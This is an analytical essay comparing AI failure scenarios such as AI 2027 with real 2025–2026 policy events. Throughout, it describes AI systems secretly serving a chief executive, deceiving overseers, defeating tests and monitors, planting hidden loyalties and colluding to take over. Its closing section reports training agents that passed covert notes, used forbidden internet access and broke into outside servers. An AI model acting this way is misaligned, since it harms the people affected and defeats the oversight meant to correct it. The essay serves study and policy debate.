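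By the end of 2028, Agent-5 runs robot factories and advises almost everyone with ambitions. It gives the chief executive slightly better advice than it gives the others, and it quietly promotes him on social media. One of his allies wins the presidency. The chief executive could probably stage a coup, but he doesn't need to. He replaces the President's advisers with his own people and becomes the country's real ruler, and Chinese diplomats learn to negotiate with him first. People enjoy peace, prosperity and better medicine. Kastner warns that such a dictatorship could turn out much worse, with a harsher police state or even genocide.

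Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20% if there is no AI takeover. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely, that means an overall chance of 1% to 10%. These estimates are guesses. They cover only a lone chief executive, so including small groups of conspirators would raise them.

### How would the usurper know that the AI is loyal?

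Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, how can its makers know that they gave it the right ones?

Both assumptions could still be true, because the person who orders the training knows what it was supposed to achieve, while an outsider has to work this out from the finished system. Kastner also allows for an institutional explanation, in which good tests exist but nobody runs them.

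Neither explanation helps this chief executive very much. He has no technical expertise, so he leaves the work to Agent-3 and has to trust it. An Agent-3 with its own aims would have wanted the same weaker checks and free hand with the next model from him. Later tests would not reassure him either, because Agent-5 can defeat them. Kastner acknowledges that an AI serving the chief executive would look almost identical from the outside to one exploiting him, and suggests that this might deter people from trying.

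The risk that the AI is disloyal might well deter a careful person. But a usurper only has to believe the AI is loyal, and an ambitious person with a very persuasive adviser may not be hard to convince. Davidson and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection that nobody may be able to align AI to anyone. People could attempt a coup with AI that is secretly misaligned, and the coup could succeed for a while before the AI seized power for itself. Obvious misalignment would be a bigger obstacle, since fewer people would stake a coup on a visibly unreliable system.

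So the difficulty of alignment makes a lasting human dictatorship less likely, but a failed attempt at one could start an AI takeover. The 2% to 20% estimate is conditional on no AI takeover, so it excludes these cases, including those where a chief executive wrongly trusts his AI.

### Would rivals or institutions stop it?

Competition between AI companies is the most obvious protection against a coup. Kastner agrees that a coup is harder when several companies have similar capabilities, because the others can resist. Davidson and colleagues also consider a single dominant project much more dangerous, but they think a serious risk remains with several equally capable companies, since executives and senior officials could still exploit their positions. Competition can also end, as it does in Kastner's story when the government hands over the rivals' computers for the sake of national security.

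Institutions are another reason for doubt. Martin rates totalitarianism as fairly implausible because totalitarian states have been rare, and finds no good evidence that AI would give them the extreme advantage most such scenarios require. Martin thinks a mild increase in authoritarianism is more likely. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's lower figure, since an outcome with a 2% chance is also implausible. Martin is also rating a larger outcome, the permanent control of most of humanity.

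Davidson and colleagues argue that coups fail because people refuse to take part. If so, the historical record is less reassuring, because past failures are weak evidence about a country whose army consists of robots. Armies will be cautious about automation, but competition with other armies pushes them to automate, and a coup does not need the whole army. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could stop the rest from intervening. This reply is convincing for a largely automated army but weaker for the years before one exists, when a usurper would have to rely on politics, hacking or a secret arsenal.

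Kastner leaves readers to judge whether anyone in such a position would try to seize power, but people at the top of the industry have long worried about it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned a fellow founder by email against a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". The email became public through the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and Kastner cites it as evidence that fear of an AI dictatorship was part of the reason for founding OpenAI.

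### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules before AI can help much with a coup. Under these rules, AI systems would obey the law and refuse to plant secret loyalties in other AI systems. No single person would command enough military AI to overthrow the government, and armies would use AI from several independent developers so that one corrupted supplier could not control all of a military's AI.

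Enforcing these rules would take technical work. Independent auditors with access to the model and its training data would look for hidden loyalties. Companies would divide the work of developing a model among several teams and have more than one person review the code, so that even a chief executive could not alter it alone. A designated team would try to break these protections under realistic conditions. Developers would also tell legislators and outside experts what their strongest systems can do, and share some of those systems with more than one trusted body. Davidson and colleagues advise against merging all development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

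A powerful leader could try to abolish these safeguards before taking over. Davidson and colleagues reply that some safeguards need other people's consent to remove. For instance, a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI supplier by itself. A leader would also have less excuse to scrap safeguards that have few drawbacks. And many potential usurpers may be opportunists who would take an easy chance but would not spend years creating one. Kastner's fictional chief executive is an example. He already has an AI that refuses nothing, and he gives the order before thinking about how to use the result.

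Kastner is fairly hopeful about this and thinks a sufficiently worried government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves much more easily than it could prevent misalignment. Kastner's recommendations include early transparency, tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the company, and no unrestricted models for executives' private use.

### Barak's case for oversight over good character

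Another hope is that AI with a good character would refuse to join a power grab. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, has a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. Barak calls it thoughtful and agrees with its aim, but he expects any defence that relies on the AI's character to fail.

Barak takes the danger itself seriously. He has written about a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter", AI tax officials who would never leak, resign or blow the whistle if a government sent them after its opponents. Existing laws do not anticipate such systems, and legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI.

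Barak first objects that relying on character would require giving the AI the freedom to defy the people it works for. He believes that Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance were good for civil liberties, yet he does not want an AI that leaks classified information when it sees fit, and he considers it undemocratic for companies to build one. The AI may also know too little to judge, because on a classified network it has only the information that reaches it there, while a human official can go home, talk to a neighbour and read the news. Armed forces also want predictable systems, so they will press for models that refuse less often.

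Barak would rather use AI as an inspector. Nobody can hide wrongdoing from it by handing over too many documents to read, and people can erase its memory afterwards, so showing it secrets is safer. He wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have access to strong AI, and he wants elected institutions to decide how governments use it.

Davidson and colleagues also want oversight, but they ask more of the AI itself. They propose that it alert independent parties when somebody requests help with a coup. That comes close to the AI whistleblower Barak rejects, although a narrow, publicly known rule would leave the AI much less discretion than Snowden had. They also argue that autonomous weapons must sometimes refuse an order that a commander insists is legal. Barak's inspectors cannot easily replace that refusal, because an inspection may take weeks and robots could surround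 a parliament in an afternoon. Oversight would therefore have to happen mostly beforehand, by settling who may command robots and how many they may command.

AI monitors can also be compromised. Barak trusts them partly because the faults of current models do not amount to a shared secret goal, so one model has no reason to hide another's misbehavior. But if a monitor and the system it watches came from the same company, a loyalty planted in both could give them such a goal. Independent monitors can also fail if they are too weak. In Kastner's story, rival companies audit Agent-5 and their tests find nothing wrong.

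## What do governments and regulators do in the stories?

Most of the proposed safeguards against a coup need a government to make rules in time and enforce them. Governments appear in the failure stories but rarely do this. Some critics complain that everyone except the leading AI company does too little to defend itself in these stories, while others say the fictional institutions are far more competent than real ones.

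### How three governments lose control

In *What failure looks like*, states that slow AI down soon fall behind. Christiano adds that his AI-run economies are good at looking prosperous, so a cautious country would probably also have to explain to its citizens why other countries seem to be doing so well. Restrictions help for a while, as people notice abuses, choose better measures of success and ban the worst practices. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to repair by reasoning about it. Christiano does not discuss what would happen if the large states slowed down together, which is what supporters of a treaty want.

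Regulators do better in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, where their fixes work by every measure they have. But by the end no official can explain why the figures are good, and more regulation of the same kind would only produce more figures. A regulator could require people to understand a system before deploying it, but that takes time, and a country that waited would be in the same position as the cautious states in Christiano's earlier story.

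The US government is more active in *AI 2027* than governments are in the other two stories, but it doesn't start helping to run OpenBrain until October 2027, when Agent-4 is already plotting.

The US government has earlier chances to intervene. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. The officials are mostly interested in its ability to hack. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and somebody mentions nationalising the company. The President's advisers, who are technology executives, warn that this would destroy what makes the company valuable. The President settles for stricter security, but China still steals the model.

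Some of the government's measures make things worse. The defence contract soon requires security clearances for everyone working on the models, and in the process staff who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their influence, for fear that they might blow the whistle. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as release to outsiders and keeps its best models in-house, so the institute doesn't get to see them. In July the American companies that are behind ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then the President is firmly on OpenBrain's side.

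In August officials finally make contingency plans. They consider seizing the trailing companies' datacentres and bombing China's. A smaller group works on what to do if an AI goes rogue, and diplomats outline an arms-control treaty. China wants such a treaty because it is losing, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down in one ending and 6–4 to carry on in the other, so humanity's survival depends on how two members vote. In the race ending, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and the warning signs disappear. China's leader, who now fears misalignment as well as America, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he agrees with them.

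After that, the government gradually loses its influence over events. Agent-5 gives the committee evidence chosen to reassure it and becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. In 2028 it persuades the armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. The two countries sign a peace agreement in 2029, but their AIs designed it for their own benefit. The agreement centres on a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both nations but actually serves the two AIs.

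Even the happier ending has no treaty in 2027. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but the talks produce nothing because neither side trusts the proposed checks or wants to look weak. The United States tightens its export controls and requires location tracking on chips.

The American government in *AI 2027* therefore acts, but late. By the time the committee has to decide, the company already depends on Agent-4 and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In February, when the model was weaker and the theft had not yet happened, caution would have meant giving up much less.

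### Would everyone else's defences stand still?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects instead that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's economy and defences stay roughly where they are. In his July 2025 essay, which Kokotajlo reposted with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he sets aside how soon superhuman AI will arrive and whether it will be dangerous by default. He argues that since cancer and ageing have cures by 2029 in the scenario, people could surely also protect themselves better than they can today.

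In the race ending, the AI releases quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until nearly everyone is infected, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin estimates what existing lines of research could do against such an attack. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission fourfold, instant testing and isolation threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it eighteenfold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Sensors that look for unfamiliar genetic sequences would also make it hard for an epidemic to spread unnoticed. The numbers are rough, but he reasonably argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and lamps in buildings.

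Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Developers with good AI could find the bugs in their software before releasing it, which would eventually favour defenders. Politicians and civil servants could use their own AI to check what a more powerful one tells them. He thinks a good chance of an attack partly failing might be enough to deter an AI that already has a comfortable position, though he does not promise that people would win.

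The defences depend on who controls them, so local authorities would have to run their own physical security, with systems that the leading AI cannot simply take over. Buterin worries that governments could get lazy and all rely on Palantir, an American company that sells them data software. He also wants a treaty on the most advanced chips, with no exemption for the military. He thinks racing to build a single dominant AI removes the countermeasures people would need if that AI turned out to be misaligned.

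Kokotajlo partly agrees. He grants that slower progress would leave more time for defences, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, which his team kept simple partly to save words. He also dislikes the idea of one dominant AI. But he expects power to be too concentrated by the time defences matter. By then, he thinks, the leading companies will have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business, and every leading AI will be misaligned. A friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. Cyber defences would not be enough either, because even if France's power grid could resist superintelligent hackers, the country would still face an army of robots from the world's two largest economies.

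Abram Demski, replying to the same post, goes further, arguing that the new defences in this world would come from AI and that the best AIs are all on the same side. If one invention could stop their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Even having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their models with similar methods on similar data.

Tom Davidson doubts that AIs could hide this so easily. A company could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defensive projects and compare them with the AI's list, and it would look suspicious if the AI had left out a good idea. Kokotajlo answers that experts disagree about such priorities all the time, so the omission would prove little. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup report with Davidson, thinks the pressure would work if the whole company applied it. Kokotajlo accepts this, but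 expects the company's leaders to trust their AI and only a few junior employees to worry.

Demski's point counts strongly against defences that haven't been invented when misaligned AIs take over research. It counts much less against defences already in place, since an air filter installed in 2026 keeps working whoever later runs the laboratories. So a lot depends on what governments do before one company pulls ahead. In the slowdown ending, they concentrate computing power in OpenBrain, which is almost the opposite of what Buterin recommends.

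Real governments may not prepare early either. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that even Covid-19 did not end risky virus research, let alone prompt huge investment in defences. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, up to five pages long and running to about 2035, and predicted that the difficulty would show up when he had to specify who builds the defences and when. That seems right, and such a story would be useful whichever way it came out.

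### Are the fictional institutions too competent?

Kendiukhov makes the opposite complaint in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), arguing that the people in these stories are too competent. He thinks an AI only slightly better than people might be enough for a catastrophe if the institutions facing it are incompetent enough (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In one of his sketches, such AIs work with human sympathisers on a supervirus. The work is slow, and some of it appears on public blogs. The people who care have no power to intervene, and those who could are busy, are helping, or have been told by someone with a vested interest that the worry is overblown and believe it.

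He suggests several other blunders that story writers should take seriously:

- A minister or political appointee rings up a laboratory and orders it to switch off its safety filters because they hurt the country's industry, or to skip alignment tests because the government needs the system by the third quarter.
- People openly help a visibly misaligned AI because they like its goals, find it exciting or expect to make money.
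- A laboratory's technical secrets reach groups with no safety culture at all.
- Officials and companies play down early warnings, including deaths.
- A company leaves out an alignment technique because it would raise costs by 2%.
- Politicians make more or less random bureaucratic decisions that don't cause the disaster but get in the way of preventing it.

Kendiukhov cites real incidents as evidence. A coding mistake at OpenAI reversed the signal used in training, and a model learned to be as sexually explicit as possible while the team slept. An AI agent began deleting the email of a director of alignment at Meta, who had to run to her computer to stop it. Another agent at Meta posted bad advice without permission, and a colleague who followed it temporarily exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have had access. Amazon admitted that outsiders could trick its coding tools into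 running some commands without a person's approval. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has said that he warned in a memo about poor protection against foreign spies, and that the company's HR department called his concerns racist.

These are good reasons to expect clumsiness, but all five come from companies, so they show little about how a ministry or an army would behave. Commenters on the post also pointed out that some of the stories already depict incompetent governments. One noted that Kokotajlo himself does not regard the American government in *AI 2027* as competent. Kokotajlo has elsewhere described it as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists. A reply in the thread concedes that many scenarios assume some incompetence, but says they don't assume enough.

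Another critic, in the discussion of the LessWrong post *AGI probably not 2027*, agrees that the scenario shows some capture and incompetence but finds the executive branch's foresight implausible, and admits that anger about American tariffs may be affecting this judgement. The fictional White House does show impressive foresight in having a plan for rogue AI and thinking about how to verify a treaty, but there are also signs of capture, as it lets OpenBrain's friends advise the President on whether to nationalise the company.

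Kendiukhov says that *What failure looks like* and Critch's story partly depict low competence, though neither treats it as a subject in itself. This overstates how well Christiano's work fits his argument, because the regulators in Christiano's 2021 story are quite good and fail at a task that has become impossible for people. If that is how things go wrong, better officials would only delay the catastrophe, whereas most of the blunders Kendiukhov describes have easy remedies. One commenter observed that people who expect low competence tend to favour pausing AI, and that hardly anybody is looking for other remedies.

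### Everyone behaves sensibly and coordination still fails

*Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how he expects things to go if they go badly. The scenario requires neither a brilliant AI nor foolish officials, and Hobbhahn does not claim that the idea is new. His default scenario used to be Christiano's *What failure looks like* with more scheming by the AI. He now pictures something like the tension of the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War.

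The danger arises because developers can align AI well enough to make it enormously useful but don't know how to align a superintelligence. The models sometimes deceive their users or try to switch off their guardrails, but developers dismiss this because the models are also very good at coding. At least three companies are within six months of one another. The step from AI that transforms the economy to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, which leaves people in charge but without enough time to prepare.

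Hobbhahn gives governments a large role. The United States passes no major law on the safety of the most advanced models, and Europe's rules survive only in weakened form. Voters dislike AI, mainly because of its effect on jobs, but few base their vote on it. The new safety institutes have little money and a weak mandate. The armed forces understand that AI matters and help companies with security, but neither side knows exactly who is responsible for what. The generals also depend on the companies to tell them what the models can do. The government has no emergency plan that would let a president take control.

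Several dangers then become serious at once. A war may start over AI, someone may use AI to create a new pandemic, a company or country may become strong enough to seize power, or the AI may take over. Hobbhahn does not say which happens first. Each actor has a plausible excuse, such as that a rival was racing or that the military would not have allowed a pause, and each blames the others.

This is close to what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, since replacing one minister or chief executive would change little. Governments could fail this way without fitting either of the critics' descriptions. They can see the danger and still race, because each thinks stopping alone would be worse.

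The scenario's weakness is that it fits almost any disaster. Hobbhahn himself finds it unsatisfying because he would rather have one decisive step to work backwards from. But if the problem is that nobody has agreed in advance who decides what, then emergency plans, clear responsibilities and a way to verify that rivals have stopped would help, even if nobody knows which danger will come first. Hobbhahn concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on work that can produce results within a year.

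### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Real governments have recently done, to some degree, everything that governments do in these stories. In early 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. When Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. This looks much like Kendiukhov's minister on the telephone. But the disputed restrictions were limits on what a customer may do with a working model, not tests of whether the model was aligned, so the case is closer to Barak's prediction that armed forces will press for AI that refuses less often.

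The European Union's Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review* in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That is the direction Hobbhahn expected. But these duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, which have little to do with AI takeover, and the same amendment also banned companies from offering AI that undresses people in pictures. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that this ban had taken effect, in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

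President Trump's position on AI changed several times within a few months. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described his administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November, he said he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave America far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against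 robust regulations* (2026).

The worry about China has stayed much the same throughout, so this is not a steady conversion. That worry is also the deciding factor for the fictional President in *AI 2027*. A task force under an intelligence chief also resembles the story, in which officials think about AI mainly as a national security issue.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures than their counterparts in the stories, who send subpoenas after the leak and later vote for payments to displaced workers. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason*, 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.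 In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The original bill has not become law, and in July Axios had already described Congress as gridlocked.

International agreement has gone about as far as Hobbhahn might have guessed. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. In *AI 2027*, European leaders also hold summits without America, but they demand a pause and China joins them.

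These events look most like Hobbhahn's scenario, with plenty of awareness, some real steps and very little coordination between the two countries that matter most. They support the scenario modestly at best, because it could fit many sequences of events. They also count against the cruder complaint that governments in failure stories are unrealistically passive. Real governments have also been active, and so far they have constrained the race about as little as the governments in the stories.

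### What did officials learn from the stories?

In Ross Douthat's interview *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), the American Vice President said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest, meaning Kokotajlo and the failure story *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves enslaved to AI under Chinese control.

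Readers disagree about what this shows. One critic on LessWrong thought it showed that the scenario had failed at its main purpose. The critic argued that so much of the scenario is a thriller about Chinese spies and stolen models that people outside AI safety come away thinking America has to win. Only the American AI ever turns out aligned, which reinforces that impression. The critic expects officials who have to choose between pausing and beating China to choose beating China every time.

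Another reader replied that Washington had wanted to beat China at every new technology for a decade before anyone wrote *AI 2027*. Given that history, a vice president who considers a pause conceivable and asks what China would do has understood something important.

The second reading is fairer to Vance, because any pause depends on the question he asked. But the critic is right that the story is easy to misread. In the race ending, an argument very close to Vance's worry wins the vote, and everyone is killed as a result. China's AI is also misaligned in both endings, so a Chinese victory would not give China control of the future. A reader who remembers the spies and forgets the endings could take the scenario as a case for racing. One interview is not enough to show what Vance took from the scenario, let alone what other officials did.

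Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since stated their recommendations explicitly. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, with a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Axios reports that under the plan several companies in several countries would advance slowly and share nearly everything except the models themselves. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the plan, give its title as *AI 2040: Plan A* and describe it as what the team thinks should happen. In it, governments act early and together, and people spend a cautious decade solving alignment and spreading power more widely. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen.

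## Why do so few stories contain a near miss or a partial recovery?

Many people in AI safety have expected governments and companies to act only after a frightening accident, not in advance as they do in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Failure stories contain such accidents. In three of the four stories in the first table, the plot depends on mistakes that people catch and correct, but a correction keeps humans in charge only in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

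One near miss came in July 2026, when an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and a human maintainer rejected the code. A near miss or lesser disaster is also a warning shot if it is visible enough to change what people believe or do about a larger danger. Covid-19 might have been one for engineered pandemics. If AI systems permanently took over two countries and people kept the rest, that would be a partial recovery.

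A near miss can serve as a warning only if someone reports it, so regulators of dangerous industries require reports even when nothing bad has happened. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes a nuclear utility that had to notify the authorities of a problem with a secondary containment building, although there was no sign that the reactor core would melt.

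### How catching small failures can remove the warning

Christiano expects some small failures in the second half of *What failure looks like*. An automated company might take the money and run, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist being shut down. People would broadly understand the problem but not how big it was, and fixing it might be expensive, so they might do nothing until they got a clear warning shot. But if they stop small failures quickly, none may grow into the medium-sized disaster that would persuade people to act.

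Catching failures early normally makes things safer, so the argument also needs a reason to expect a large failure later. Christiano's reason is that AI systems seeking influence have an incentive to behave well only as long as people could recover from a revolt. People remove the clumsy systems that fail early, which leaves the patient ones in use.

In the comments, Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He compared them to world leaders, who could all launch coups on the same day but probably won't. Wei Dai replied that the systems might expect to gain more from a catastrophe than from following the rules, or might fear that people would take back their influence. He added that in China's Warlord Era many commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo's objection matters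 here because systems that could not coordinate would probably revolt at different times, and the first revolt would warn people about the rest.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the warnings disappear because people are good at fixing the problems they find. Penalties for fraud teach AI advisers to predict what will look suspicious next year and avoid it. This stops frauds that somebody would eventually have discovered, but not those that nobody would ever discover. Adding cameras leaves fewer undiscoverable frauds but doesn't eliminate them. By the end, people would have prevented any catastrophe that would have shown up on camera, because the AI would have forecast it. The catastrophe that does happen starts with the machines disabling the sensors.

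People also stop listening to AI watchdogs. For a time, the watchdogs can explain why a minor incident is part of something worse, and people act on their explanations. But a watchdog trained to find frightening stories always finds one, and eventually nobody can tell which are true. Some AI auditors say there is no problem, while more sceptical ones always say there is a problem but they can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand.

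All this assumes that corrections teach AI systems what people notice rather than what people want. If corrections mostly taught systems to behave well, fewer near misses would mean less danger.

### Close calls or total defeats?

The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments on *What failure looks like* that its wording hid how completely people lose. A *Vox* article by Dylan Matthews had read the first half as a story about human irrelevance, with no robot armies seizing control. Christiano agreed that readers had misunderstood the end state. He had focused on the earlier period because people could still have done something then. He also thought that readers who pictured killer robots would underestimate the problem, since building AI that avoids killing people is probably the easier part.

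Christiano's median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they would most likely still have solved enough of the problem to prevent the most obvious disasters for a long time. He suggested that he and Shulman might differ in overall optimism. The most realistic failures are close calls if most futures go well, but if most go badly, they are failures in which people never came close to succeeding.

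An example with invented numbers shows why. Each possible future gets a score for how far the work on alignment exceeds what the problem requires, and a score below zero means failure. The scores follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of futures within 10 points of the average. An optimist puts the average at +15 and a pessimist puts it at −15.

| Share of all futures | Optimist | Pessimist |
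|---|---|---|
| Failures of any size (below 0) | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Failures by less than 5 points | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Failures by more than 15 points | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Narrow escapes (0 to 5 points) | 9.2% | 4.4% |

About two thirds of the optimist's failures are close calls, and only one in fifty is a heavy defeat (by more than 15 points). For the pessimist, a tenth of failures are close calls and more than half are heavy defeats. The two curves differ only in where they are centred. The contrast would be weaker if extreme outcomes were more common than in a bell curve.

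The last row helps explain why near misses are scarce in the stories. The optimist expects more narrow escapes than failures of every size combined, but anyone writing a failure story has already excluded the escapes. Christiano could therefore think a lucky escape is quite likely and still never write about one.

Shulman replied that intermediate outcomes are unstable. In his view, people who have fairly well-aligned AI will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse earlier damage, such as manipulation by social media that maximises clicks. If they have lost the power to reverse such damage, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future. In the example, a future that scores −3 during the crisis would then move towards one of the two extremes. If Shulman is right, writers have good reason to leave out partial recoveries. The two men also disagreed less than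 it first seemed, since Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow the slow decline he had described, perhaps within about a year.

Another commenter, SoerenMind, doubted that people could recover so easily. An AI that is only somewhat aligned may also pursue the wrong goal when people ask it to solve alignment, so its help is useful only if they can check its answers. If they can, supervising AI would not have been very hard in the first place.

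Shulman then described an exception to his rule, in which several centres of power, each combining people and AI, are closely matched, and AI systems take over some of them before the others solve alignment. For example, the United States and China might fall to their AI systems and robot armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control. The AI-controlled and human-controlled states could then both survive indefinitely.

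In this sketch, a partial recovery would require Japan to hold out against two AI-run superpowers, which is roughly what Kokotajlo thinks France could not do. The patchwork becomes more plausible the more evenly power is balanced when the first takeover happens. Stories in which one company pulls far ahead rule it out from the start.

### Would people heed a warning?

Even a visible near miss helps only if somebody responds to it. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) doubts that governments would respond well enough. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, to push governments towards sensible policies on biological risk as practice for AI. One test was whether countries would ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

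That should have been an easier problem than AI. A pandemic had just killed millions of people, much of the research depended on public money, and in Soares's view hardly anyone except a few researchers wanted it. AI has enormous commercial backing, and its danger is harder to explain. Yet by his account campaigners had achieved almost nothing. He argued that anyone who still expected governments to behave sensibly after a warning had to explain why good advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

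Several people disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that governments had acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001, repaired computers before the year 2000, helped to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War and set up systems to track asteroids. This commenter thought governments respond better when a threat could affect decision-makers personally, does its harm at a definite moment and has a known remedy. Another asked what the failed campaigns had consisted of, and said that influencing pandemic policy in Britain had seemed easy. A third noted that activists normally expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform. Someone else suggested that a warning might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down without any new law, which could give safety researchers a couple of extra years.

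One of Soares's defenders answered that Soares was not claiming that governments always fail. In Soares's view, AI is harder than anything they have handled, so even a response as good as the one to the year 2000 bug would not be enough. This position is easier to defend, but it changes the question from whether governments respond to warnings to whether their response would be enough. The critics have good examples of governments responding, but neither those examples nor one pandemic settles whether a response to AI would be enough.

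Later discussions focus more on how to recognise and use a warning. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that early work on AI safety often assumed there would be no meaningful warnings, and that this now looks less likely because AI abilities are uneven and progress may be slow. It also argues that almost nobody is preparing for warnings, especially ambiguous ones.

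Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, gives a reason to prepare in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Seeing a computer talk changed her mind at once, but only because she had already spent years working out what such a machine would mean. She thinks several earlier warnings failed because even experts could not agree on what was happening.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* says that, to be convincing, an AI would have to subvert security measures in a way that made sense only if it was misaligned and trying to escape. Anything with a more innocent explanation would probably not persuade people.

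### The warnings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, companies and a government institute disclosed a series of incidents that tested these views. The best-known began at OpenAI in May, when agents in training discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store, although the company had not intended them to communicate. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet use. On 27 June an alert led staff to a security test in which agents were using the store in the same way, and OpenAI reports that the staff on call saw no need to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed the store in early July, the security team rebuilt it and testing resumed. Within about a day, the agents had a new message board and were using the internet again.

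OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents went looking for the answers elsewhere. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. Some agents refused to take part, and one hesitated until another posted "GO".

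Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, made the connection the next day and announced it on 21 July.

That announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during security exercises. An outside partner's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it was offline. The earliest incidents dated from April, and two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

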